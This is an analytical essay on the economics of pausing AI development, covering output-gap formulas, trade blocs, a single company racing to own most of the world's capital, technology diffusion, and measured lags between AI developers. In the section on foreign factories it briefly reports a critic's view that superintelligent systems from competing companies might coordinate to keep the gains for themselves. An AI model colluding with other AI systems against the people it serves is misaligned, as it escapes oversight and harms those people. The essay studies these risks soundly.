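| 4–5% | Moll and Imas's baseline with AI | 14–18 years |
| 15% | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, 2030 | 5 years |
| 30% | Threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 years |
| 100% | Davidson's estimate for physical capital soon after general AI | 1 year |

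World growth would have to rise about eightfold to count as explosive, and about 27-fold to match the opening case. At the present rate, a country that paused and did not grow at all for a year would fall less than 4% behind.

Much of AI's visible contribution to growth so far comes from building it. Demand for chips has lifted forecasts for South Korea, and investment in data centres has supported the American economy. This is the half of the loop in which output buys machines. The other half, in which machines do people's work and raise output further, is hard to find in national figures. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market as relatively muted, even though use of AI has grown quickly. Even so, 69% of the chief economists the World Economic Forum surveyed in August 2026 expected meaningful productivity gains, according to Gulf News' *WEF survey*.

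The loop is easier to see inside AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. It also reports that by August AI was completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The company made these measurements itself, and AI doing a large share of the work doesn't imply an equally large gain in speed. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, think the gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

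Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating without more staff or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests, and estimate how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. For progress to keep accelerating, the gain has to be at least 15% per point. Using the speed-ups reported for AI engineers, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The estimate is rough, but it has been rising.

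Ordinary growth today doesn't rule out much faster growth later. Jones and Tonetti compare three paths. Growth explodes on the first, eventually slows to a very low rate on the second because machines never learn a few tasks, and falls between the two on the third. For the next 75 years, output per person looks much the same on all three.

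## How a pause becomes a smaller share of world output

Suppose two equal economies would grow in the same way if neither paused. If one pauses for a year, it ends the year the size its rival was a year earlier. It is behind by whatever the rival gained in that year, which would be a few percent at today's growth rates and far more if AI makes growth explosive.

### The output gap after a pause

Let Y(t) be the output at time t of an economy that never stops growing. The rival's output is Y(t). The pauser stands still for a time P and then carries on from the point where it stopped, so its output at any later time is Y(t − P), the level the rival had reached P earlier. The output gap is

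G = Y(t) / Y(t − P).

G is the factor by which the rival's economy grew over the most recent period equal in length to the pause. The pauser's share of the two economies' combined output is 1 / (1 + G).

When growth is steady, the formula becomes G = 2^(P/D), where D is the doubling time. A country that pauses for one year misses one doubling if output doubles every year, and twelve if it doubles every month.

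| Rival's growth | Output gap after one year | Pauser's share after one year | Pause that cuts the share to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.03 | 49.3% | 14 years |
| 30% a year | 1.3 | 43.5% | 18 months |
| Doubles every year | 2 | 33% | 7 months |
| Doubles every three months | 16 | 5.9% | 53 days |
| Doubles every month | 4,096 | 0.024% | 18 days |

The pauser's own output doesn't fall in any of these cases. Its people are as rich at the end of the year as at the start, and its share of world output falls only because the rival has grown. A government that looked only at its citizens' incomes could therefore miss most of this loss.

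Among the explosive cases, an economy that doubles every year has the most support. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* and Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* both use input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machinery. Both arrive at a doubling about once a year. *The industrial explosion* gives the same figure for robot factories that use present-day physical technology. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three estimates use the same method and nobody has built such an economy. Doubling every month would require technology well beyond today's.

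Under steady growth, the relative gap stays the same after the pause because both economies are again growing at the same rate. The pauser can close it only by growing faster than the rival. If its output doubles 10% more often than the rival's, it needs ten years to make up for a one-year pause. This is true at any doubling time, because faster growth means the pauser loses more doublings during the pause but regains them proportionally faster. With monthly doublings, though, the rival's output would have to double 120 times in those ten years, and physical limits would end that growth long before then.

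### When growth keeps speeding up

If growth accelerates, the gap widens even after the pauser has resumed. Under Forethought's equation, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output. Substituting this equation into the formula for the gap gives

G = [1 − kY₀(t − P)] / [1 − kY₀t] = 1 + P × kY₀ / (1 − kY₀t) = 1 + P × g(t),

where g(t) is the rival's growth rate at time t. The gap after a one-year pause is therefore one plus the rival's current growth rate.

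In the earlier example, output first doubles in eight years and becomes infinite in year 16, so both economies start out growing at 6.25% a year. One of them pauses for the first year only.

| Year | Rival's growth rate at that moment | Output gap | Pauser's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% a year | 1.07 | 48.4% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.13 | 47.1% |
| 12 | 25% | 1.25 | 44.4% |
| 14 | 50% | 1.5 | 40% |
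| 15 | 100% | 2 | 33% |
| 15.5 | 200% | 3 | 25% |
| 15.9 | 1,000% | 11 | 8.3% |

The rival's clock-time lead is one year throughout, meaning the pauser reaches every level of output exactly a year after the rival did. But growth accelerates, so the same delay leaves the pauser with a smaller and smaller share of world output. Its share is still above 47% after eight years, so a pauser that watched only the gap would think at first that the pause had done it little harm.

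The date of the pause makes no difference in the long run. If the pauser had waited until year 13 to stop for a year, it would still be one year behind in year 15, with the same 33% of world output. An early pause seems to do less damage only because the loss appears later. This is a strange result for a country that paused when growth was 6%, and it depends on assuming that the pauser gains nothing from its rival's progress.

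In an essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson applies the same reasoning to countries that start at different sizes. He says that if they grow separately, the largest eventually produces more than 99% of world output, provided growth is fast enough for output to double every couple of years. A footnote gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the next country's. At today's 3% growth, that is a lead of about 14 years. If both economies later double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times as large.

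This figure depends on the leader having doubled every two years for the whole 14 years. In Davidson's equation, growth reaches that pace only gradually. When the leader's growth rate reaches about 35% a year, which corresponds to a two-year doubling, a 14-year lead gives a gap of 1 + 14 × 0.35, or roughly 6. The gap reaches 128 when the leader is growing at about 900% a year, some forty days before the formula gives infinite output. Davidson is right that a fixed lead in time becomes overwhelming if growth gets fast enough, but growth must either become much faster than he suggests or stay fast for many years.

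The gap widens much later if growth accelerates more slowly. In Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 25%, not 100%. Starting again from 6.25% a year, and ignoring the time that research takes, the rival would be growing at about 9% in year 15. The gap from a one-year pause would then be 1.09, and it would not reach 2 until about year 46. So people who agree that growth will accelerate can still disagree by decades about when a short pause becomes serious.

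### When the rival reaches the ceiling

Suppose physical limits cap output at 160 times its starting level. The rival in the table reaches that cap in year 15.9, when its output is 11 times the pauser's. The rival then stops growing, while the pauser continues along the same steep path, one year behind.

Half a year after the rival reaches the ceiling, the gap has fallen to a factor of 6. Five weeks before the end of the year it is a factor of 2, and at the end of the year the two economies are equal again. The gap is widest when the rival reaches the ceiling, and it takes exactly P, the length of the pause, to close. The timing is the same under steady growth. If output doubled every month, the gap would stay at a factor of 4,096 until the rival reached the ceiling, then halve every month for a year.

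In reality, growth would probably slow before reaching the ceiling, as the cheapest energy and materials ran out, so the gap would peak earlier, at a lower level, and take longer to close. The two ceilings may also differ. If each country's maximum output depends on the land and sunlight it controls, a small country will still produce less than a large one after both reach their ceilings.

A pauser might lose nearly all of its relative standing at first but none of it in the very long run. Forethought likewise concludes that leads in general would be temporary if technology alone produced them. But a gap of 11 that lasts a few months matters if the rival can use those months to make it permanent, for instance by seizing resources the pauser would need to grow.

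### Unequal sizes and trading blocs

When the two economies start at different sizes, the existing ratio between them is multiplied by the growth factor of the one that doesn't pause. Forethought puts the United States at about 25% of world output and China at about 20%, so the American economy is 1.25 times as large. If the United States stood still for a year while China grew by 30%, China would be slightly ahead. If China's economy doubled in that year, it would be 1.6 times the size of the American one.

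If the United States paused for a year while all other countries kept growing, its share of world output would fall from 25% to 24.5% if they grew by 3%, to 20% if they grew by 30% and to 14% if their output doubled. Whether a lone pause produces a dominant rival depends on how many other economies take off alongside that rival. After a year of doubling, China would still have only 23% of world output, because the other growing economies would have doubled too. If China's output doubled each year while everyone else's stood still, China would reach half of world output after two years.

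Under accelerating growth, a larger economy's lead in size is also a lead in time. Setting the formula for the gap equal to the ratio of the two economies gives the length of that lead. Suppose a bloc produces 55% of world output, everyone else produces 45%, and the bloc is growing at 10% a year. Its economy is 1.22 times as large as everyone else's combined, which is a lead of 0.22 / 0.10, or 2.2 years. If the bloc pauses for less than that, it is still larger when it resumes and still pulls away, but if it pauses for longer, the others pull away instead. When growth reaches 100% a year, the same 55% share is a lead of less than three months.

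Davidson's threshold of one half comes from an objection about trade. Countries that trade heavily buy one another's machines and ideas, so their growth depends on their combined output, and bigger trading blocs grow faster whatever the size of their members. The United States could not outgrow the world from 25% of world output, because the other 75% could trade among themselves and grow faster. It also could not easily bargain its way up to half. If it refused to trade, its share would shrink towards zero, so a threat to stop trading would not be credible. The natural deal would split the gains so that every country's share stayed the same, and in a century of trade the United States has never gained a majority of world output.

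An actor that already produces more than half of world output can refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI might reach that share, and compares that country to Britain, whose share rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. American output is now a third as large as the rest of the world's. If it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the US would produce about 73% of world output. The same increase would take China, whose output is now a quarter as large as the rest of the world's, to two thirds.

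The comparison is suggestive at best. Britain took four centuries to gain that share and never came near half of world output, so its history doesn't show whether a country that already produces a quarter could do the same. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) considers a similar question, whether AI might cause another Great Divergence, the historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. It treats the future effects as uncertain and concentrates on data about investment, performance and adoption.

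A bloc might lose its majority of world output sooner. Forethought puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, for a total of 50.5%. If the whole bloc stopped growing while the rest of the world grew at today's 3%, it would lose its majority in about eight months. The shares are too rough to give an exact date, but a majority this small would survive only a short pause, even at ordinary growth rates.

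Trade can also protect a pauser. If the pauser and the rival trade so heavily that they grow as a single economy, they grow at the same rate once the pause is over, and the gap stays at what the rival gained during the pause. In the example that began with 6.25% growth, the gap would stay at 1.07 instead of reaching 11. A pauser is therefore much safer if both sides keep their markets open than if the rival cuts it off.

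### Could a leader afford to stop trading?

No country makes everything it needs. Chips depend on suppliers in many countries, and the machines that print the most advanced ones come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very expensive, perhaps cutting everyone's output to a third for a while. But he argues that if every country's output fell by the same proportion, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. Because its threat to stop trading is credible, that country may never have to carry it out, and could negotiate a deal that avoids the loss and still lets it outgrow the others. It could also reduce its dependence on trade gradually, so that its output never fell and only grew more slowly for a time.

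Fast growth makes the threat more credible because economies recover from losses sooner. Output that has fallen to a third of its previous level recovers after about 1.6 doublings, which takes 37 years at 3% annual growth, 19 months if output doubles every year and about seven weeks if it doubles every month. Few governments would accept nearly four decades of losses to gain an advantage over their rivals, but some might accept seven weeks.

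This argument is weaker if the losses are unequal. A rival that depends on the pauser for some essential part would lose more from a break than the pauser, and the pauser could slow the rival down by refusing to sell. A LessWrong commenter on the Forethought essay argued that a company with superintelligent AI could get round even ASML by buying the firm, poaching its staff, or paying its suppliers to help build rival machines within six months. Davidson answered that ASML had built its factories from many years' worth of those suppliers' output, so replacing it would take many months even with far better engineering. Davidson added that ASML could also wait and deal with the runner-up in the AI race. The two agreed that ASML is one of the hardest cases, and the commenter thought that robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing would be much easier to obtain.

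Another objection to the majority argument is that the bloc might split. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might prefer that nobody started. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could reassure them, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away. The second answer is stronger, because an alliance of six or more governments has no one above it to prevent a split, and its members would have to trust one another for as long as the growth lasted.

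### One company against the rest of the world

Forethought also considers the case of a single AI company. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips, or by lobbying for rules that keep others out. Since AI would soon do far more thinking than people, this monopoly would give the company control of nearly all the world's cognitive labour. It would still need factories, robots and power stations to turn that labour into output.

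The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, roughly four times yearly world output. No company could buy half of that, so to own a majority it would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose a company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a competitor's AI catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with $512 trillion (2⁹), more than everyone else combined.

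At the yearly doubling that Davidson expects soon after general AI arrives, $1 trillion would grow to less than $2 trillion in nine months. The calculation also assumes the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion, although some of it would be growing too.

Davidson later decided that his scenario had started too early. The company's AI and robots would keep improving after the AI reached human level, so the scenario should start once the burst of software progress had ended. His revised version gives the company a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month at first and faster later. To overtake $400 trillion, the capital would have to double almost eleven times in six months, or once every 17 days on average. Davidson still doesn't expect this to happen, though he finds it more plausible than he did. A government would also have strong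 reasons to intervene as one company's industrial strength approached its own.

If a company did attempt this, even a brief pause could end the attempt. In the first version of the calculation, stopping for one month leaves the company with $256 trillion after nine months, well short of what everyone else has. If its staff asked for a month to think, the company would know that stopping too soon meant gaining nothing from a 160-fold lead in growth. But by the same arithmetic, if a company had a narrow lead and no prospect of a monopoly on AI, the main effect of a pause would be to shift its business to competitors.

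### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a pause stops all growth, which few real pauses would do. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) describes a pause in which spending on AI training initially falls by 90%. Chips become cheaper as a result, so people use more of them to run existing AI, and robotics continues to improve at roughly the same pace. The post predicts interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation. Higher rates would reflect markets' expectation of faster growth, so these guesses imply that a pause would prevent much of the growth, but far from all of it.

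When the pauser keeps growing, the ratio of the rival's output to the pauser's is multiplied by the rival's growth factor divided by the pauser's. If the two start with equal output and the rival doubles in a year while the pauser grows by 30%, the rival ends the year 2 / 1.3, or 1.54, times as large as the pauser. The pauser then has 39% of their combined output, compared with 33% if it had not grown.

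An economy that stops accelerating loses much less ground than one that stops growing. Suppose two economies of equal size follow Forethought's equation and are growing at 50% a year. The pauser halts AI research, so its growth stays at 50% for a year while the rival's speeds up. The rival's output doubles, while the pauser's rises by 65% because growth compounds during the year. The rival then produces 1.21 times as much as the pauser, compared with twice as much if the pauser had stopped growing completely. The pauser is about eleven weeks behind the rival instead of a year.

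This gentler result may not last. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that as AI comes to drive most technological progress, stopping AI will stop nearly all growth. Halting the whole AI-driven economy would then cost about what the formula predicts. Halting research alone costs less only while existing AI and robots can keep adding to output.

The formula also assumes that the pauser restarts at full speed. It might restart more slowly if skilled staff have moved to the rival, suppliers have closed, or customers have signed contracts elsewhere. It might instead grow faster than before if it saved some of its output during the year or used the time to plan which factories to build. The pause might also lead the rival to slow down, if it was racing only out of fear, or to speed up, if the pauser's idle chips and engineers became available.

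Measured output is an imperfect guide to which country is ahead. Goods count for less in GDP when robots make them very cheap, so a country that makes a thousand times as many of them may have far less than a thousand times the measured output. Two countries can also have the same output when one builds more robots and the other builds more holiday homes, although only the first is investing in faster growth.

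Finally, the formula keeps the clock-time lead fixed, but a lead in AI might lengthen or shorten by itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this with two blocs, one of which gets a temporary head start in AI. The model tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Developers learn how to improve AI when it is widely used, better AI raises income, and higher income pays for more hardware. But knowledge also spreads to the follower, which tends to close the gap.

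Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them, and this share barely changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start mostly made the bad outcomes worse. With 12 months, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20 in 46% of runs where investment adjusted slowly, and in 57% where it adjusted quickly. Under steady growth, a one-year pause produces a gap that large only if output doubles every 55 days. In Sytsma's model, a much smaller initial lead can grow to that size because being ahead widens the lead further.

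These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his simulations, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. He drew the strength of each effect at random from wide ranges, some of which he describes as speculative. For the effect of better AI on further AI progress, he drew uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5. A positive value means that a lead in technology reinforces itself, so about five eighths of the runs assumed this from the start. Those runs produced about 96% of the 100-fold gaps. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can control it reliably. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster when it was further behind, the gaps that grow without limit in his model would probably settle at a very large but finite size.

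A head start also differs from a pause by one of two equals. The leader in his model temporarily has better technology, wider use of AI and more hardware, whereas the pauser's rival has only an extra year of growth. His results are most useful for showing that the length of a pause may matter less than whether leads in AI reinforce themselves or fade.

The losses from a pause fade fastest if the pauser can copy its rival. If it could reproduce a year of the rival's progress in three months, it would then be only three months behind. With output doubling every year, the rival would be ahead by a factor of 1.19 instead of 2.

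## Whether the one who paused can catch up by copying

The formula for the output gap assumes that the pauser learns nothing from its rival. In practice, a country that has fallen behind can buy, read about, take apart or steal much of what the leader invented, and it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Economists call this spread of technology diffusion. Davidson argues that one country could outgrow the world, and of the objections he considers, he thinks diffusion is the most likely to defeat his argument.

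### How technology reaches a follower

The simplest route is for the pauser to buy its rival's robots or pay for access to its AI. It can then use them at once without knowing how to make them. It can also take the robots apart. Davidson, in his Forethought essay, thinks no government could realistically stop another country from getting hold of a few chips, phones or robots and dismantling them. With AI, the pauser can ask the rival's system a great many questions and train its own system to give similar answers, a method called distillation.

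Publication can help a follower even when it leaves out the details. OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph showing that its results improved with more computing power. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, presumably because rivals knew that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its own reasoning model, R1, by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Spies and hackers can get some of what the leader won't sell or publish, and a follower also learns when the leader's companies manufacture in the follower's country.

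Copying has helped countries catch up before. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods, partly by adopting existing technologies.

A government that wanted to stay ahead would have to block profitable foreign sales by its own companies, which compete with one another to sell abroad. It would give up some output now for a larger share of world output later. Davidson expects a state to manage this only in unusual circumstances, such as a coup by a small group that wants dominance, or an alliance of democracies determined to outgrow authoritarian countries. A single AI company can decide on its own what not to sell, so a paused company with one dominant competitor may have fewer ways to copy than a paused country whose rival is a whole economy.

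### Closing part of the gap each year

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed a simple equation for copying. They were comparing the best technology available with the technology actually in use, but economists have since applied the equation to leading and following countries. Let T be the leader's level of technology and A the follower's. Each year the follower closes a fraction f of the gap:

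yearly rise in A = f × (T − A)

If the leader's technology grows at a rate g, the follower's eventually grows at g too. When the gap is small, the follower has little to copy, so it grows more slowly than the leader and slips back. When the gap is large, it has a lot to copy and grows faster. The gap stops changing when the follower's yearly rise, f × (T − A), equals g × A. Rearranging gives

A / T = f / (f + g).

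Suppose f is 10% a year and output grows at the same rate as technology. The formula uses continuous rates, so an economy that doubles every year has a g of about 69%.

| Leader's growth | Follower's output as a share of the leader's | How far behind in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 77% | almost 9 years |
| 30% a year | 28% | 5 years |
| Doubles every year | 13% | 3 years |
| Doubles every month | 1.2% | 6 months |

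Faster growth shortens the follower's delay from nine years to about six months, but the follower ends up much smaller relative to the leader. At 3% annual growth, a leader expands by about 30% in nine years, while one that doubles every month grows more than eightyfold in just over six months.

If f rises in proportion to g, the follower stays at the same percentage of the leader's level. With f at 10% a year, it would take about seven years to halve the gap with a leader that stood still. To stay at 77% of the leader's level, the follower would have to copy fast enough to halve such a gap in under four months if the leader's economy doubled every year, and in nine days if it doubled every month.

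The table understates how far a pauser can catch up if it restarts its own research, because it describes a follower that only copies. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) adds the follower's own innovation to the equation. If h is the rate at which the follower would grow without copying, its technology settles at f / (f + g − h) of the leader's. When h equals g, this is 1, so a pauser that innovates as fast as its rival will eventually catch up even if it copies slowly, though this may take a long time. With f at 10%, a pauser that resumes at half its rival's level reaches three quarters after about seven years, and a rival that doubles every year has grown 128-fold by then. If the pauser's own research yields only 60% growth a year against the rival's 69%, its technology never rises much above half the rival's level.

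Copying may also get harder as a follower drops further behind, because the follower lacks the skills and equipment to use what the leader has. Benhabib and Spiegel test a version of the equation in which the follower closes a smaller fraction of the gap the wider the gap becomes. A pure copier with f at 10% still settles at 70% of the leader's level if the leader grows at 3% a year. But if the leader grows faster than 10% a year, the copier's level falls towards zero relative to the leader's.

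Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fitted this harsher version better. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of about 1.8 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries they identified below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Their paper was a preliminary draft. A pauser with universities and capable AI is also in a far better position than those countries were. But a follower's AI may eventually matter as much for copying as schooling did. If so, a long halt to AI research might leave the pauser too far behind to copy well.

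### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Followers can copy public ideas more easily than secret ones, so a rival might try to keep its discoveries to itself. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that secrecy could keep an AI project far enough ahead to take over the world. He assumed that advanced AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Based on history, he thought a 30-year technological lead would have been decisive during the industrial era, so with advanced AI a lead of between four months and three years might be enough.

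Kokotajlo argued that a project could extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which people often object no single project could do. In his simple model, every project can use all the public ideas plus any it has discovered and kept secret. The project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, so it makes progress fastest and adds to its secrets fastest. The rest of the world may discover more in total, but each rival can use only the public ideas and its own secrets.

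Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would speed up far less than invention, because they would still depend on people and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet it tested its first atomic bomb four years after the Americans. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy. He also thought it wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors already supported companies such as DeepMind through years of losses. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

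Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument was mistaken because he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in clock time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so the project is three years ahead. If everyone's progress speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 secrets keep the project less than four months ahead. It would need ten times as many secrets to stay three years ahead.

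He compares the leader and follower to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one sets off three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This corresponds to every project keeping all its ideas secret, and it is also the pauser's position in the formula for the output gap. If 90% of the first car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance between them grows a little, while the time between them shrinks greatly. The wind represents public discoveries that anyone could use, which in this case make up 90% of the leader's new ideas.

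Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive in such a period, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology. He gave up the claim that a project could easily keep such a lead while the world sped up around it. But he thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others in this way, but not that a smaller entity such as a corporation might.

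If most progress is public, the correction favours a pauser, because the rival's one-year lead shrinks as the world speeds up. But if the rival makes most of its own progress in secret, it stays about a year ahead. One reader of the review suggested that technology might speed up much more than leaking and spying, making it easier to accumulate secrets. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would offset the automatic shrinking of its lead.

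### Does copying speed up when invention does?

*The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (Comin, 2014) reports that new technologies have spread from rich to poor countries increasingly quickly, but that poor countries use them less intensively once they arrive. Incomes have still diverged. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, according to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022).

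Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses past delays in the spread of technology to predict what happens to poor countries if AI accelerates growth in rich ones. The internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about fifteen years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. In the paper's central scenario, poor countries automate ten years later than rich ones. By the end of a 25-year window, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

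A rich pauser wouldn't face most of the obstacles that cause this delay. Poor countries have little money for machines, low wages that make robots a bad investment, unreliable electricity and few firms ready to use the technology. Coefficient Giving combines these obstacles in a formula, in which the delay depends on how much more machines cost relative to labour in the following country than in the leading one. A country at a tenfold disadvantage lags by about ten years if machine costs halve every three years. A pauser at a twofold disadvantage would lag by three years, or by three months if costs halved every three months. The delay shrinks as progress speeds up, so the pauser keeps its relative standing. But this depends on the rival selling it the machines.

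When Davidson's essay appeared in 2025, he and Kokotajlo argued over whether AI would speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo objected that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than technology does today, other countries' engineers will still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it will be out of date. Davidson didn't see why AI would speed up inventing a product more than copying it. The copier also has AI and starts with clues, such as the product itself or whatever the leader has published.

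Davidson assumed that followers would also have very capable AI, while Kokotajlo was thinking of human engineers trying to copy a superintelligence. Kokotajlo accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil each had their own superintelligent workforce, they might copy almost 100 times faster too.

A pauser would probably have AI, but older AI than its rival's. Kokotajlo used the *AI 2027* scenario to estimate how much this would matter. In that scenario, when AI has made the leader's algorithmic research 100 times faster, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson thought the leader's advantage might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He agreed that a follower using older AI might plausibly be too slow to catch up. Kokotajlo added that if a follower only three months behind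 copied a product within a month or two, the copy would probably still be obsolete. These are rough guesses based on one very fast scenario, and the follower would be much closer if AI progress were slower.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would happen when the software burst ended. Davidson expected AI software to run into limits at some point, after which followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If building the new factories and robots took many more years, followers would have time to copy those too. Kokotajlo expected industry to take off before the burst ended. By the time a follower had comparable AI, the leader might already own more than half of the productive capital that mattered, and it could have spent the months in between finding ways to hold the follower back. Davidson thought this would require physical capital to double in less than about three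 months soon after the burst, and said it was hard to know whether that would happen.

They agreed that spying would become less useful once AI systems replaced the people who now know the secrets. Davidson thinks this matters little, because he suspects that most technology spreads through sales and publication.

If this is right, a country's ability to catch up depends heavily on what it paused. A country that halts its factories but continues AI research will end the pause with AI as good as its rival's, and can use it to copy whatever machines the rival has developed. A country that halts AI research will have to copy them with AI that is a year old, unless the rival sells it access to something better. In Nelson and Phelps's terms, halting AI research reduces f at a time when g may be rising.

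### Factories on foreign soil

Davidson also thinks technology will spread because the leader needs other countries' factories. If the United States has the best AI, it will have plenty of thinking to sell, but to make physical goods it will also need workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are elsewhere. American AI companies could earn a lot by directing German workers in German factories to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, so each generation would start out spread across the world. The American government could ban such deals, but its companies would lose much of their revenue and might lose customers to Chinese AI.

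It is less clear who would profit. If a single American company controlled the best AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several competed, the German factory owners might keep most of them. Davidson adds that the output would count towards German GDP and that Germany could tax it. Kokotajlo compared the arrangement to European colonists building railways, mines and plantations in Africa, America and India, which did not make those places equal to Europe. Another critic doubted that superintelligent systems from competing companies would compete, since they could coordinate to keep the gains for themselves. Davidson also leaves open whether American companies might gradually buy up the world's factories, or instruct their AI not to help anyone copy their technology.

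Even if the profits went abroad, foreign investment could help a country that had stopped only its own AI research. Its factories would keep improving under the direction of its rival's AI, its government would tax the new machines, and its workers would learn from them. But the country would depend on a rival that could withdraw the AI at any time. A country that had paused the building of factories and robots would have to abandon the pause to use this route, since it would be letting foreigners build what it had forbidden its own companies to build.

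### How far behind AI's followers are

AI developers already copy one another, and several groups have measured how far behind the followers are. Many of these measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models lagged by an average of three months on its capabilities index. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January.

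How far open models lag behind closed ones varies with the test. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that leading open models do about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, whereas evaluations run between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead and that their lead has narrowed since January 2025.

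Earlier lags were longer. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek's R1 then came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, although it did not fully catch up. This is some evidence that copying gets faster, but it comes from only a few models, and Epoch's estimate of the average lag has not fallen since 2025.

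The United States and China are probably the best comparison for two rival powers, but measurements of the gap between them differ. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), concludes that the performance gap "has effectively closed", with the two countries having traded the lead several times since early 2025. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026, compared with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

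The two figures differ partly because one measures the gap in time and the other measures it in test scores. A follower might be only 2.7% behind on a test and still need months to gain those last points. The two sources also disagree about who has been in the lead, which the difference in units can't explain. Their tests must measure somewhat different abilities, so it would be unwise to rely on either figure alone.

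Even a lag in months can mislead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches each open model to the first closed model that scored at least as well. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of hard tests, a score closed models had reached 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model had scored 60, and open models could take more or less than 3.4 months to reach 60.

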